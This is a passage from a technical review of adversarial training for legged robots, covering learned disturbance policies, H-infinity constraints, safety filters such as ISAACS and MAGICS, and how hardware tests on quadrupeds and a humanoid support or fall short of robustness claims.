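Shi and colleagues also compared the two policies without an adversary by having a real robot walk on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress. The robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy, but with the retrained one it reacted to the slipping and sinking and stayed up.

The attack didn't include either surface itself, though the adversary's forces on the feet were meant to imitate slipping. The comparison therefore gives some support to RARL's idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors. It is also closer to ordinary working conditions than a corrupted orientation reading is. But the evidence is limited to photographs and videos of selected runs, and luck could have affected how either policy performed in them.

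Outdoors, the robot used the retrained policy to travel over rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads with small rocks. Shi and colleagues show no comparable runs with the original policy, which had already performed well on difficult ground, so the outdoor runs mainly show that the policy kept its existing abilities after retraining.

Neither the paper nor Shi and colleagues' project page gives trial counts for any of the hardware tests, so readers can't tell whether the robot lost its balance on the whiteboard in one attempt out of one or nine out of ten. The missing counts matter least for the 3° attack, where one failure is enough to show that the policy can fail. They matter much more for the retrained policy, because calling it robust means claiming that the robot reliably stays up.

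### Later work

No one seems to have published a repeat of the attack on a real ANYmal. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites the work as evidence that an attacker could exploit vulnerable moments in a robot's stride, perhaps by watching its video feed. That goes beyond what Shi and colleagues tested. Their adversary received information about the stride and could have used it to time its attacks, but no experiment isolated the effect. The adversary also received the policy's other internal inputs, which an outsider would not normally have.

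In the closest follow-up on hardware, *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues trained a walking policy for TopA, a 70-centimetre, 20-kilogram robot with two legs. Their adversary changed the commanded velocity and the robot's reading of which way is down, and pushed on its feet. They first trained the policy for 1,000 iterations without the adversary. They then ran five rounds of training, each with 200 iterations for the adversary followed by 200 for the policy.

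Unlike Shi and colleagues, they tested a policy trained without the adversary but with the same rewards and domain randomization. In simulation, they pushed each robot's torso with constant forces of up to 30 newtons for 10 seconds. The average time before a fall was 9.71 seconds with adversarial training and 8.48 seconds without it. The gap was much wider when they added a lot of random noise to the velocity commands. At the highest noise level, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs and the other in 12, though both almost always succeeded with the mildest noise.

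The baseline may have been weak. The adversarial rounds doubled the policy's training to 2,000 iterations, and Maslennikov and colleagues don't state whether the baseline trained for that long. The baseline also fell during one simulated test of plain forward walking, which is odd because it coped well with mild command noise at the same speed.

On the real robot, both policies completed an indoor course of about 100 metres over tile and wood, past glass doorframes and through narrow corridors. The adversarially trained policy took 3.1 minutes and the baseline about 6, or roughly 0.54 and 0.28 metres per second. Maslennikov and colleagues consider this a large improvement, but the result measures speed rather than resistance to disturbances. They don't report any pushes on the course or the number of runs. The adversarially trained policy also ran for 40 minutes in public demonstrations without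 anyone intervening, though they give no comparable figure for the baseline.

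## A quadruped trained against a learned pushing force

Shi and colleagues attacked the real ANYmal without using forces. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained walking policies against a learned adversary, called the disturber, that only pushes the robot and was used only in simulation. They then moved the finished policies to two Unitree quadrupeds, the Aliengo and the A1, and people kicked, shoved and dragged the robots.

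### Random pushes are hard to size

Engineers commonly train walking robots with random pushes of up to about 30 newtons. When Long and colleagues raised the limit to 100 newtons, training collapsed. Raising the limit gradually from zero prevented the collapse, but the policy still did worse than one trained against the disturber. They attribute the collapse to strong pushes overwhelming a policy that can barely walk. Later in training, random pushes may be too easy, partly because they seldom come from the direction that would unbalance the robot.

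The disturber is a neural network that receives the robot's state and outputs a three-dimensional force of up to 100 newtons. It can therefore push hardest when the robot is least able to recover. It can also adapt to the policy's skill, starting with light pushes and moving to more damaging ones later.

If nothing limits the disturber, though, it may push hard from the start and defeat the policy so often that the policy learns little. Zhai and colleagues had this problem with their quadrotor. As each network learns, it also changes the problem the other has to solve, so a stride that withstood the disturber's earlier pushes may fail against its new ones.

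### Limiting the performance lost per newton

Long and colleagues, like Zhai and colleagues, restrain the training with a rule from H-infinity control. The error must stay below a fixed multiple of the disturbance:

$$\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}<\eta$$

Here w is the disturbance over time, z is the error it causes, and the double bars denote the total size of each. The symbol "sup" means the highest value the ratio can reach over all disturbances. The constant η (eta) is the multiple, and a smaller η means a steadier machine.

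To apply this to walking, Long and colleagues define the error as lost reward. The robot earns task reward for following its commanded velocity, keeping its body level and staying at the right height. If $R_{\max}$ is the most task reward it could earn in one step and R is what it does earn, the cost is

$$C=R_{\max}-R$$

The robot also earns rewards for smooth movement and for respecting its physical limits, but these don't count towards the cost.

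The basic constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|-C(s_t)\,\big]>0$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step t, $d(s_t)$ is the force that the disturber chooses in that state, and 𝔼 is an average over the states the robot passes through. A push of 20 newtons, for example, may cost the robot no more than 20η on average.

Suppose the robot can earn a task reward of at most 1 in a step, and η is 0.02 per newton. If the disturber pushes with 10 newtons and the robot earns only 0.7, the shortfall is 0.3. The ratio of shortfall to force is 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.03 per newton, which is above the limit η. A 10-newton push allows a shortfall of 0.2, so the robot has exceeded the allowance by 0.1.

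The disturber is trained to maximise C − η‖d‖, the cost it causes minus a penalty for the force it uses. The 10-newton push scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A 40-newton push that raised the cost to 0.6 would score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the disturber does better with the lighter push. It scores highest by finding the moments and directions in which a small force raises the cost a lot.

Requiring a robot to meet the basic constraint at every instant would be too strict, because even a good recovery starts with a stumble. Long and colleagues therefore use a more flexible version:

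$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|-C(s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\,\big]>0$$

V(s) is a third network's estimate of the future cost from state s. The constraint loosens if V falls from one step to the next, because the robot is recovering, and tightens if V rises, because the robot's situation is getting worse. In the example, if V drops from 2 to 1.85 during the step, the left side becomes 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.05, and the robot satisfies the constraint.

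### Enforcing the constraint during training

Dual gradient descent is a standard way to train a network under a constraint. It turns the constraint into an extra term in the network's objective, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. If L stands for the left side of the flexible constraint, training repeats this loop:

1. Run the policy and the disturber together in simulation and record the states, forces and costs.
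2. Update the policy to increase its ordinary reinforcement-learning objective plus λL.
3. Update the disturber to increase C − η‖d‖.
4. Change λ to λ − αL, where α is a small step size.
5. Move η a tenth of the way towards the ratio of total cost to total force in the latest batch.

Step 4 enforces the constraint. When the policy violates it, L is negative, so λ grows and the next update puts more weight on reducing the cost. For example, if L is −0.1, λ is 1 and α is 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. When the policy satisfies the constraint by a wide margin, λ shrinks and the ordinary objective dominates the update again.

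Long and colleagues prove that if a policy meets the flexible condition in every state it regularly visits, its long-run average cost stays below η times the average force. The V terms cancel when added over many steps, much as the stored energy does in the dissipation inequality Zhai and colleagues used for their quadrotor.

The proof gives limited protection because training enforces the condition only on average over a batch and only against the current disturber, whereas the original H-infinity requirement covers every possible disturbance. Step 5 also changes η during training. If the policy gets worse and the measured ratio rises to 0.03, as in the example, η rises from 0.02 to 0.021, which loosens the limit. The constraint keeps the policy and the disturber in balance, but an engineer can't use it to specify in advance how much performance the robot may lose per newton.

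### Four policies in simulation

Long and colleagues trained four policies, which differed in whether the pushes were learned or random and whether training included the H-infinity constraint:

| Policy | Pushes in training | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Learned | Yes |
| Without constraint | Learned | No |
| Without disturber | Random | Yes |
| Baseline | Random | No |

The random pushes came from all directions, and their maximum force rose steadily to 100 newtons over the first 2,000 of 5,000 training iterations. All four policies trained on the same slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, with the same domain randomization, which varied ground friction, motor strength and control-system delay, among other things.

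This design is better than those of most of the hardware studies, because the matched baseline is also trained with random pushes of the same maximum size.

Long and colleagues told each simulated robot to walk forwards at 1 metre per second on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, and ran three tests:

- **Continuous random forces.** Forces of 0 to 100 newtons changed as often as the controller acted. The full method and the baseline followed the command about equally well on slopes and blocks, and the full method did better on stairs. The policy without the constraint failed immediately on all three terrains.
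- **Sudden blows.** A force of 150 newtons from a random direction hit the robot every four seconds and lasted half a second. The full method followed the command best on every terrain. Both partial versions did worse than the baseline, and the one without the constraint hardly moved forward.
- **A new learned attack.** Long and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new disturber against it for 500 iterations. The full method again did best overall.

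The small gap between the full method and the baseline in the first test isn't surprising, because forces that change at every step tend to cancel out and the baseline had been trained with random forces of that size. The blows are a harder test because they exceed the training limit by half. The new disturbers are harder still, since each was trained to exploit the weaknesses of the particular policy it faced. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of check on their retrained ANYmal policy. The full method had some advantage against the new disturbers, because it had been trained against one produced by the same procedure.

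The two partial versions help explain where the benefit comes from. The policy can't change the disturber's force directly, so the constraint affects it mainly by putting extra weight on the task rewards. The constraint doesn't seem to help without learned pushes, since the policy trained with the constraint and random pushes did worse than the baseline under sudden blows.

The failure without the constraint is the clearest result in the study. In the equations, the constraint appears in the policy's objective and the penalty on force appears in the disturber's, so removing the constraint would leave the penalty in place. The ablation therefore shows that the policy needed the constraint to keep its cost in proportion to the pushes, but not necessarily what happens when the disturber is completely unrestrained.

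Long and colleagues report the three tests as curves of the robot's speed over time. The curves are enough to rank the policies, but they don't give a failure rate that another laboratory could try to match.

### Counting falls on two legs

Long and colleagues also trained a simulated A1 on a harder task, walking on its hind legs. This was the only experiment in which they counted falls. They compared the full method with a baseline trained on random pushes, and limited both kinds of push to 50 newtons during 10,000 training iterations.

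In each 20-second episode, the robot received a 0.2-second blow every 5 seconds. Long and colleagues ran 32 episodes for each condition, with blows of 100 to 150 newtons along each of three axes. The robot trained against the disturber fell less often in every condition except a vertical force of 140 newtons.

They suggest that the A1 is so light that a vertical force of this size might lift it off the ground. That doesn't explain why their method still did better at 150 newtons. Chance is a simpler explanation, because vertical blows caused very few falls with either policy. The scale on the graph for vertical blows stops at 8 falls, compared with 100 on the graphs for the two horizontal axes.

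The disturber never used more than 30 newtons during this training, while the random pushes averaged 50. The robot trained with lighter pushes therefore coped better with blows several times stronger than any it had trained on. The 50-newton limit on the random pushes may have applied to each axis separately, which would explain how their average could be as high as the limit.

Long and colleagues conclude that well-chosen pushes are more useful than bigger ones. The result fits that view, but the pushes used to train the two policies differed in strength as well as in how they were chosen. Perhaps 50 newtons was too much for a robot learning to balance on two legs, and smaller random pushes might have worked nearly as well. A second baseline with random pushes of up to 30 newtons would separate the two explanations.

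### What people did to the real robots

The project page for *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* accurately describes its experiments on real robots as qualitative. Long and colleagues filmed all the tests but did not count outcomes. They ran only policies trained with the full method, except in one clip that also shows the manufacturer's controller, and no test included a matched baseline.

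In the hind-leg tests, the A1 stayed up after a collision with a 3-kilogram object and while someone pushed its body. The project page shows a robot hit by 3-kilogram and 5-kilogram balls while "standing", the paper's word for the hind-leg task, and another clip shows an adult pushing it. These are filmed demonstrations with no other controller for comparison. The captions give the mass of each ball but not its speed, which also affects the strength of the blow, and there is no measurement of how hard the adult pushed.

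Staying up on two legs after such a collision is impressive for a robot built to walk on four. It shows that the policy works outside the simulator and can keep the robot upright after at least some real blows. But the baseline also withstood some blows in simulation, so a real robot running it might have stayed up too.

In the leg-dragging tests, an adult pulled on one of a quadruped's legs as it climbed a flight of stairs and again as it came down. These tests were also filmed without a count of the results or a comparison with another policy. The disturber produced only one force at a time, and that force appears to have acted on the body. If so, the policy hadn't practised against leg pulls, and success would suggest that training against body pushes prepares a robot for other forces too. Testing this properly would require dragging the leg of a robot running the baseline policy on the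 same stairs.

Of the hardware tests, only the one on a greased surface compares the policy with another controller. Long and colleagues greased a flat surface and filmed two clips of their policy on it and one of the robot's built-in controller. That controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the robot's motion a short time ahead and picks the forces that should work best. They don't report the number of attempts or falls for either controller.

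A manufacturer's controller is a weak comparison for this purpose, as the PID controller was for Zhai and colleagues' quadrotor. The simulator varied friction, among other things, at random, with a coefficient as low as 0.2, so all four simulated policies, including the baseline, had trained on slippery ground. If the learned policy handles grease better than the built-in controller, domain randomization alone might explain it.

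In other clips from the paper, people kicked the Aliengo on stairs and slopes, pulled on it as it jumped from high platforms, pushed its body while it ran, and tugged it as it crossed a slippery surface. These clips were again selected, and none shows a second controller for comparison. Their variety is some evidence that the policy transferred well, because one that had transferred badly would probably not get through so many situations, even with several attempts at each. But viewers can't tell how many attempts Long and colleagues made or what the failures looked like.

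The missing comparison would have taken fairly little work. Long and colleagues had already trained the baseline for their simulated tests, so they could have loaded it onto the Aliengo and repeated the pulls and kicks. Swinging a weight from a fixed height would have made the blows repeatable. Long and colleagues also promised to publish their training and deployment code, which would let another laboratory with the same robot run the comparison.

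### A 2026 method that uses the ratio as its objective

Lee and Lee had earlier restrained a simulated quadrotor's adversary by penalizing the force it used. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) introduces their later method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA). They tested it only in simulation, on a pendulum and a double pendulum that a moving cart has to balance.

In CoDRA, the ratio is the objective that the two players fight over:

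$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k\|w_k\|^2\right]}$$

The numerator is the total cost c of doing the task badly, and the denominator is the total squared size of the disturbance w. γ is the discount factor. The controller is trained to lower J, and the adversary is trained to raise it.

Lee and Lee take the logarithm of J, which turns the ratio into a difference, so percentage changes matter instead of absolute ones. A 10% stronger push increases the squared size by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than about 21%. This removes the need to choose η or a penalty weight. Lee and Lee point out that the method has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because J measures one controller against one adversary and not against the worst possible disturbance.

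They trained each method 20 times from different random starts, then removed the adversaries and applied a constant sideways force. On the double pendulum, CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes at a force of 4. The five methods in the main comparison, which included RARL and domain randomization, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, just beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and the others fell in 87% to 100%. On the easier single pendulum, CoDRA had no clear advantage, and RARL did slightly better under the strongest force.

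Lee and Lee also trained a controller with random forces. On the double pendulum, it did better than the other alternatives to CoDRA in most conditions, but its cost at a force of 2 was 2.54, compared with CoDRA's 0.62. When they changed the masses of the pendulum's links instead of pushing it, the average difference between CoDRA and random forces was too small to rule out chance.

The random force changed at every step, while the test force stayed constant. Random forces that stayed constant for a whole episode would have been closer to the test and might have narrowed CoDRA's lead. Lee and Lee list more complex robots as future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether the method helps a legged robot, simulated or real.

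## Safety filters trained against an adversary and tested by pulling the robot

Shi et al. and Long et al. made the walking policy itself more robust. A safety filter is an extra layer that checks each action the task policy proposes, such as a set of joint movements, before it reaches the motors. If the filter predicts that the robot could still keep its balance afterwards, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over, and its only task is to keep the robot from falling.

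Engineers can train a filter once and use it with any task policy, even a clumsy one. The difficulty is deciding when the filter should intervene. A filter that kept the robot crouching would prevent almost every fall, but the robot could never walk anywhere. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal filter as one that overrides every unsafe action and no safe one. Exact methods can compute such a filter only for machines with up to five or six state variables. A quadruped has 36: the position and orientation of its body, the angles of its 12 joints, and the speeds of all of these. Nguyen and colleagues therefore approximated the filter with neural networks trained against a learned adversary.

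### Training the fallback and the disturbance together

The training method comes from *ISAACS* (2022), in which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac trained a fallback controller and a disturbance policy together in simulated zero-sum games. The disturbance policy is the learned adversary. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run simulated games in which the fallback controls the robot and the adversary disturbs it, and record what happens.
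2. Use the records to train a critic, a network that estimates how each game will end. Adjust the fallback to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary to lower it.
3. Play saved versions of both against each other and keep a leaderboard of the strongest.

The leaderboard helps to stop either side from overfitting to its latest opponent, much like the saved "movers" in GraspARL.

*ISAACS* evaluated the method on an autonomous car. For quadrupeds, Nguyen and colleagues changed the rules of the game. The fallback now has to bring the robot to a stable stance, in addition to avoiding a fall on the way. The score is

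$$J=\max_{\tau}\;\min\Big\{\ell(x_\tau),\;\min_{s\le\tau}g(x_s)\Big\}$$

where $x_s$ is the robot's state at step s. The failure margin g is negative when any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. The target margin ℓ is zero or more when the robot is nearly still in a low, four-legged stance. J is therefore zero or more only if the robot reaches that stance without falling first.

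In an invented example, a stumbling robot has failure margins of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06 over three steps, and target margins of −0.5, −0.2 and 0.03. It reaches the stance at the third step, where J is the smaller of the target margin, 0.03, and the lowest failure margin so far, 0.04. J is therefore 0.03, and the fallback wins. If the second failure margin had been −0.01, J would have been −0.01 and the adversary would have won, however well the robot stood afterwards.

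The critic learns this score one step at a time, from the equation

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{\ell(x),\;\max_u\min_d V(x')\big\}\Big\}$$

Here x′ is the state that follows x after the fallback's action u and the disturbance d. The inner maximum compares the robot's present stance with the best result it can still reach against the worst disturbance, and takes the better of the two. The outer minimum counts any fall as a loss.

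The adversary chose a force of up to 50 newtons and where on the robot's torso to apply it. All training took place on flat ground.

### Three simulated seconds before each decision

Nguyen and colleagues also use the adversary after training, while the real robot walks. Their gameplay filter makes each decision as follows:

1. Copy the robot's current state into a simulator.
2. Let the task policy act briefly, then switch to the fallback, with the adversary pushing the simulated robot throughout.
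3. Allow the task policy to continue if the simulated robot reaches the stable stance within 3 seconds without a fall. Otherwise, use the fallback on the real robot.

A separate computer ran this check about 3.5 times a second on a single processor core. The filter in *ISAACS* was more cautious. It calculated the whole range of states that disturbances could produce and overrode the task policy about five times as often as the least restrictive filter would have. Simulating a single game avoids much of this caution. The justification for simulating only one is that a fallback that beats the strongest possible opponent must also beat all the others.

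If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found a permitted disturbance that defeats this fallback, at least in the simulator. But a learned adversary may not be the worst possible opponent, so a better one might have toppled a simulated robot that stayed up. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise against relying on the filter alone in a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

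### Pulling a Spirit S40 with a rope

The hardware tests used two quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2. The task policy was a simple hand-designed gait. In the main test, the S40 walked to a goal while a person pulled a rope attached to its torso. A force gauge on the rope took 1,000 readings per second and warned the person at 80% and 100% of the 50-newton limit used in training.

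In another test, the S40 crossed a 2-by-4-metre area with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 centimetres high. The filter used no cameras and had been trained only on flat ground.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the gameplay filter with the unfiltered gait and with a critic filter. The critic filter skips the simulation and intervenes whenever the trained critic gives the proposed action a low score. Each controller had ten runs per test:

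| Controller | Tugging runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugs withstood, up to 55 N | Terrain runs without a fall | Average time to cross terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |

The filter clearly helped this gait withstand tugs. Its lead over the critic filter is less certain, because a gap of three runs in ten could easily be chance, but it also did better in the terrain test and in the counts of individual tugs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can reproduce a hand pull exactly, and they treat the comparison as rough.

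The robot fell three times with the gameplay filter, twice from tugs of no more than 55 newtons, close to the training limit. In every run that ended in a fall, the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, slightly above that limit.

The filter also slowed the robot down. On the irregular terrain, it overrode the gait 19% of the time, and successful crossings took 2.5 times as long as without it. The slowdown is reasonable if falls are expensive, but it means the filter did more than intervene at the last moment.

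### The Go2 and its factory controller

For the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the filter with the same settings and added a comparison with the manufacturer's walking controller. The person also pulled harder in some runs, to more than four times the training limit:

| Controller | Runs without a fall | Highest peak in a successful run | Lowest peak in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | 215 N | 104.4 N |
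| Manufacturer's controller | 7 of 10 | 134.7 N | 94.3 N |
| Hand-designed gait, no filter | 0 of 10 | none | 15.3 N |

The gameplay filter and the manufacturer's controller each survived all five runs in which the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. A difference of one run in ten doesn't establish that the filter is better than the manufacturer's controller. More impressively, the filter brought a gait that fell every time without it up to roughly the same standard.

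### An adversary against random disturbances

Neither comparison shows whether the filter needed an adversary in training. A smaller test on the S40 gives better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran several controllers directly on the robot, pulled it from the left and right with the rope at low and high angles, and recorded the largest force that each controller withstood. One controller came from the same kind of reach-the-stance training, but with random disturbances in place of the adversary. (The paper calls it "RARL + DR", where RARL stands for reach–avoid reinforcement learning and has nothing to do with Pinto and colleagues' method.) The forces are in newtons:

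| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback network, trained against the adversary | 100.5 | 150.3 | 121.6 | 121.9 |
| Fallback network, trained with random disturbances | 46.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 72.1 |
| Complete fallback used in the filter | 87.1 | 61.1 | 99.3 | 59.1 |
| Hand-designed gait | 83.2 | 96.9 | 82.8 | 59.0 |
| Fixed stance | 151.9 | 173.7 | 140.3 | 142.6 |

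In every direction, the network trained against the adversary withstood more force than the one trained with random disturbances, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. Few hardware experiments include this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that random sampling rarely produces worst-case disturbances. Each disturbance here has six components, and the chance of drawing a damaging combination of force and position shrinks quickly as the number of components grows.

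But the robot withstood the most force when it simply held a fixed stance. The complete fallback, which uses the network until the robot reaches the stable stance and then holds that stance, did worse than either part alone, perhaps because switching between them unsettled the robot. In one direction, it did worse than even the randomly trained network. The learned network is still useful because a fixed stance can't rescue a robot that is already stumbling, but this test didn't measure how well the network recovers from a stumble.

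Each figure is also a maximum from pulls made by hand, so one lucky pull could raise it. Two other fallbacks overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone pulled the rope. One used ordinary rewards for success and failure, and the other came from ISAACS training that only penalised falling. These failures support the decision to make the fallback aim for a stable stance.

### A new attack in simulation

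Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished controller in simulation, as Shi and colleagues had done with their retrained ANYmal policy. Each pair then played 1,000 games.

The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in only 3% of games against the adversary trained to beat it, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances from the same permitted range. The critic filter kept the robot safe in 44% of games against its own adversary but only 10% against the gameplay filter's. The critic filter's 44% therefore seems to be higher than the gameplay filter's 3% because its adversary was weaker.

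The 3% is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' own standard, which is that a robot should withstand every force within its stated limit, just as an elevator must carry every load up to its rated weight. Some games may have begun in positions from which no controller could recover, since the robot also fell in more than a tenth of the games with random disturbances. But such positions can't explain most of the difference, because every pairing used the same 1,000 starting positions. The adversary inside the filter evidently missed many damaging attacks.

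No one ran the new adversary on a real robot. Its pushes would have faced the same practical problem there as the foot forces left out of the ANYmal attack.

### MAGICS and a 120-newton pull

In ISAACS training, the critic, the fallback and the adversary each improve without accounting for how the others will respond, so training can oscillate without settling. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the critic's updates to account for how the fallback and the adversary will react. They also made the adversary learn faster than the fallback, so that the adversary stays close to the most damaging response. They prove that the method converges to an equilibrium if training starts near one.

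Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS on a real Go2, with ISAACS as the baseline. Both sets of policies used the same network design and trained for 1.5 million steps against an adversary limited to 50 newtons of force. On the robot, each set ran inside a filter that relied on the critic's score rather than simulated games. A person then pulled the robot from different angles with varying force.

With the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for the full 25-second test under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS policy, it failed under pulls that peaked below 120 newtons. Wang and colleagues plot the force over time for each policy but don't state how many runs they made.

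If there was only one run per policy, the result is weak evidence about which method is better. Runs varied widely in the earlier Go2 tests of a filter built on ISAACS-style training, where the robot fell in one run with a peak force of 104.4 newtons and stayed up in another with a peak of 215. The MAGICS test also has no baseline trained without an adversary, so it can compare two ways of training against an adversary but can't show whether either is better than training without one.

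### Why the peak and the training limit measure different things

A peak of 120 newtons is 2.4 times the training limit of 50, but it doesn't show that the robot was 2.4 times as robust as its training required. The adversary could apply the full 50 newtons for any length of time, while the pull that peaked at 120 may have lasted only a moment.

The effect of a push or pull depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a pull rises steadily to 120 newtons and falls back to zero within 0.2 seconds. Its impulse, the force added up over time, is ½ × 120 × 0.2 = 12 newton-seconds. A steady 50-newton push for one second has an impulse of 50 newton-seconds. If nothing resisted them, the pull would change the speed of a 15-kilogram robot by 0.8 metres per second, and the 50-newton push would change it by 3.3 metres per second.

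The adversary can also push on any point of the torso, in any direction, at the worst moment in the robot's movement. A person holding a rope can pull only on a fixed attachment, from where they are standing, and generally can't time the pull to a particular joint angle.

The robot's behaviour also affects the reading. The force drops if the robot steps towards the person and slackens the rope, and peaks higher if the robot braces itself. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the S40, one policy moved with the rope and they couldn't pull it any harder in 10 attempts. A low peak may therefore mean that the robot yielded sensibly, and a robot that withstands a high peak may still be vulnerable to a well-placed push of 50 newtons or less.

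A more useful comparison would report the whole force curve, along with the pull's duration, direction and point of contact, and then replay the same pull in simulation. Wang and colleagues' force plots provide part of this information.

### Jumping a gap

A filter that only prevents falls would keep a robot from jumping across a gap, since staying on the near side is safer. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that also preserves the robot's chance of completing the task. In the test, a Go2 had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay upright. The task policy only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to turn the walk into a jump.

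They trained the filter in two stages, each with its own learned adversary. In the first stage, it learned from which states on the far side the robot could stay safe indefinitely. In the second, it learned how to reach those states. On the robot, the filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that still satisfies

$$Q(x,u,d^*(x,u))\ge\beta(V(x))$$

Q is the critic's score for taking action u in state x under the adversary's chosen disturbance $d^*$. V is the estimated value of the current state, and β sets how quickly the safety margin may shrink.

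In simulation, the trained disturbance policy pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 newtons. In 1,000 episodes per filter, the robot crossed and landed safely 86.9% of the time with the new filter, 63.3% with a filter that aimed for the far side but didn't require the robot to stay safe there, and 0.7% with one that only avoided falls. All three filters guarded against disturbances, so these figures show the value of specifying the task properly but don't isolate the benefit of the adversary.

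Oh and colleagues show a real Go2 building up momentum, crouching, crossing the gap and staying upright after landing. They don't report the number of attempts or any external force applied to the robot. The crossing is good evidence that a fairly athletic movement transferred from simulation, but the robustness figures all come from the simulator.

### A Go2 against a human opponent

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter in a game between a Go2 and a person. The attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop the attacker. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

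They used MAGICS to train the filter against a learned adversary that tried to drive the robot into one of these failures. They then trained the playing policies with the filter already in place. The policies' opponents were also learned, and included earlier versions of the policies, but they were competitors trying to win the game, as in the drone pursuit games. Only the filter was trained against a learned adversary in the full sense. The human opponent used strategies that neither the filter nor the playing policies had encountered in training.

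The comparison policies had no filter on the real robot. Their training discouraged safety violations in other ways: by ending the episode, by subtracting a fixed penalty, or by limiting violations to a budget with one of two algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. Each policy played ten rounds in each role:

| Training method | Touchdowns when attacking | Safe rounds when attacking | Successful defences | Safe rounds when defending |
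|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends on violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The filtered policy did best at the task in both roles, but it beat the next-best method by only two touchdowns and one defence, which could easily be due to chance. CPO's perfect safety record as a defender is misleading, because the robot wandered passively across the field and never stopped the attacker.

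The human player also influenced the result. The person's peak speed against the filtered policy averaged 2.14 metres per second when defending and 2.40 when attacking, the highest for any policy. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtered policy faced the most demanding play. That's plausible, but a person also has less reason to run fast when the robot falls early in the round.

Wu and colleagues added the same filter to the comparison policies after training, but only in simulation. In the attack-defence game, this made three of the four safer. The policy trained with early termination was no safer than before, and its win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. The policy trained with the filter from the start won 77.5% of its games. Adding a filter after training can therefore reduce performance considerably, because the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to override.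 None of the simulated or physical games included a filter trained without an adversary, so the results don't show how much of the safety came from adversarial training.

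## Humanoids trained against selective attacks and against their own upper body

In *Keep on Going*, Yang Zhang, Zhanxiang Cao and colleagues trained a humanoid against a learned adversary that chose when to cause errors in the robot's sensors and motors. They then counted how often the real robot crossed five kinds of ground. Their baseline was a policy trained with random errors of the same types, within the same limits.

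The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. It had two tasks, each with its own policy and adversary. The first was to follow a commanded velocity over uneven ground. For this, the policy used 121 ground heights from a one-metre square around the robot, taken from a map built with a laser scanner on its head. The second task was to copy recorded human movement with the whole body, including a long dance.

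### An adversary with an on-off switch

The adversary for the walking task could interfere in four ways:

- add errors to the robot's readings of its own movement, such as its joint angles
- stretch the height map, or shift it up or down
- add errors to the policy's commands
- change the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers, and the torque the motors produce

The adversary for the copying task had the same options apart from the height map, which that policy doesn't use.

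At every time step, the adversary also sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 (attack) or 0 (do nothing). The command that reaches the joints is

$$a_t=\pi(s_t+b_t\,\delta_{s,t})+b_t\,\delta_{a,t}$$

where π is the robot's policy, $s_t$ is the correct set of readings, $\delta_{s,t}$ is the error added to the readings and $\delta_{a,t}$ is the error added to the command. When the switch is at 0, both errors disappear.

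Attacking has a price. The adversary is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R_t\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t b_t\right]$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the adversary's reward for destabilising the robot. It includes a bonus for a fall and rises with the robot's tilt, rate of tipping and vertical speed. The constant λ is the penalty for each step with the switch on.

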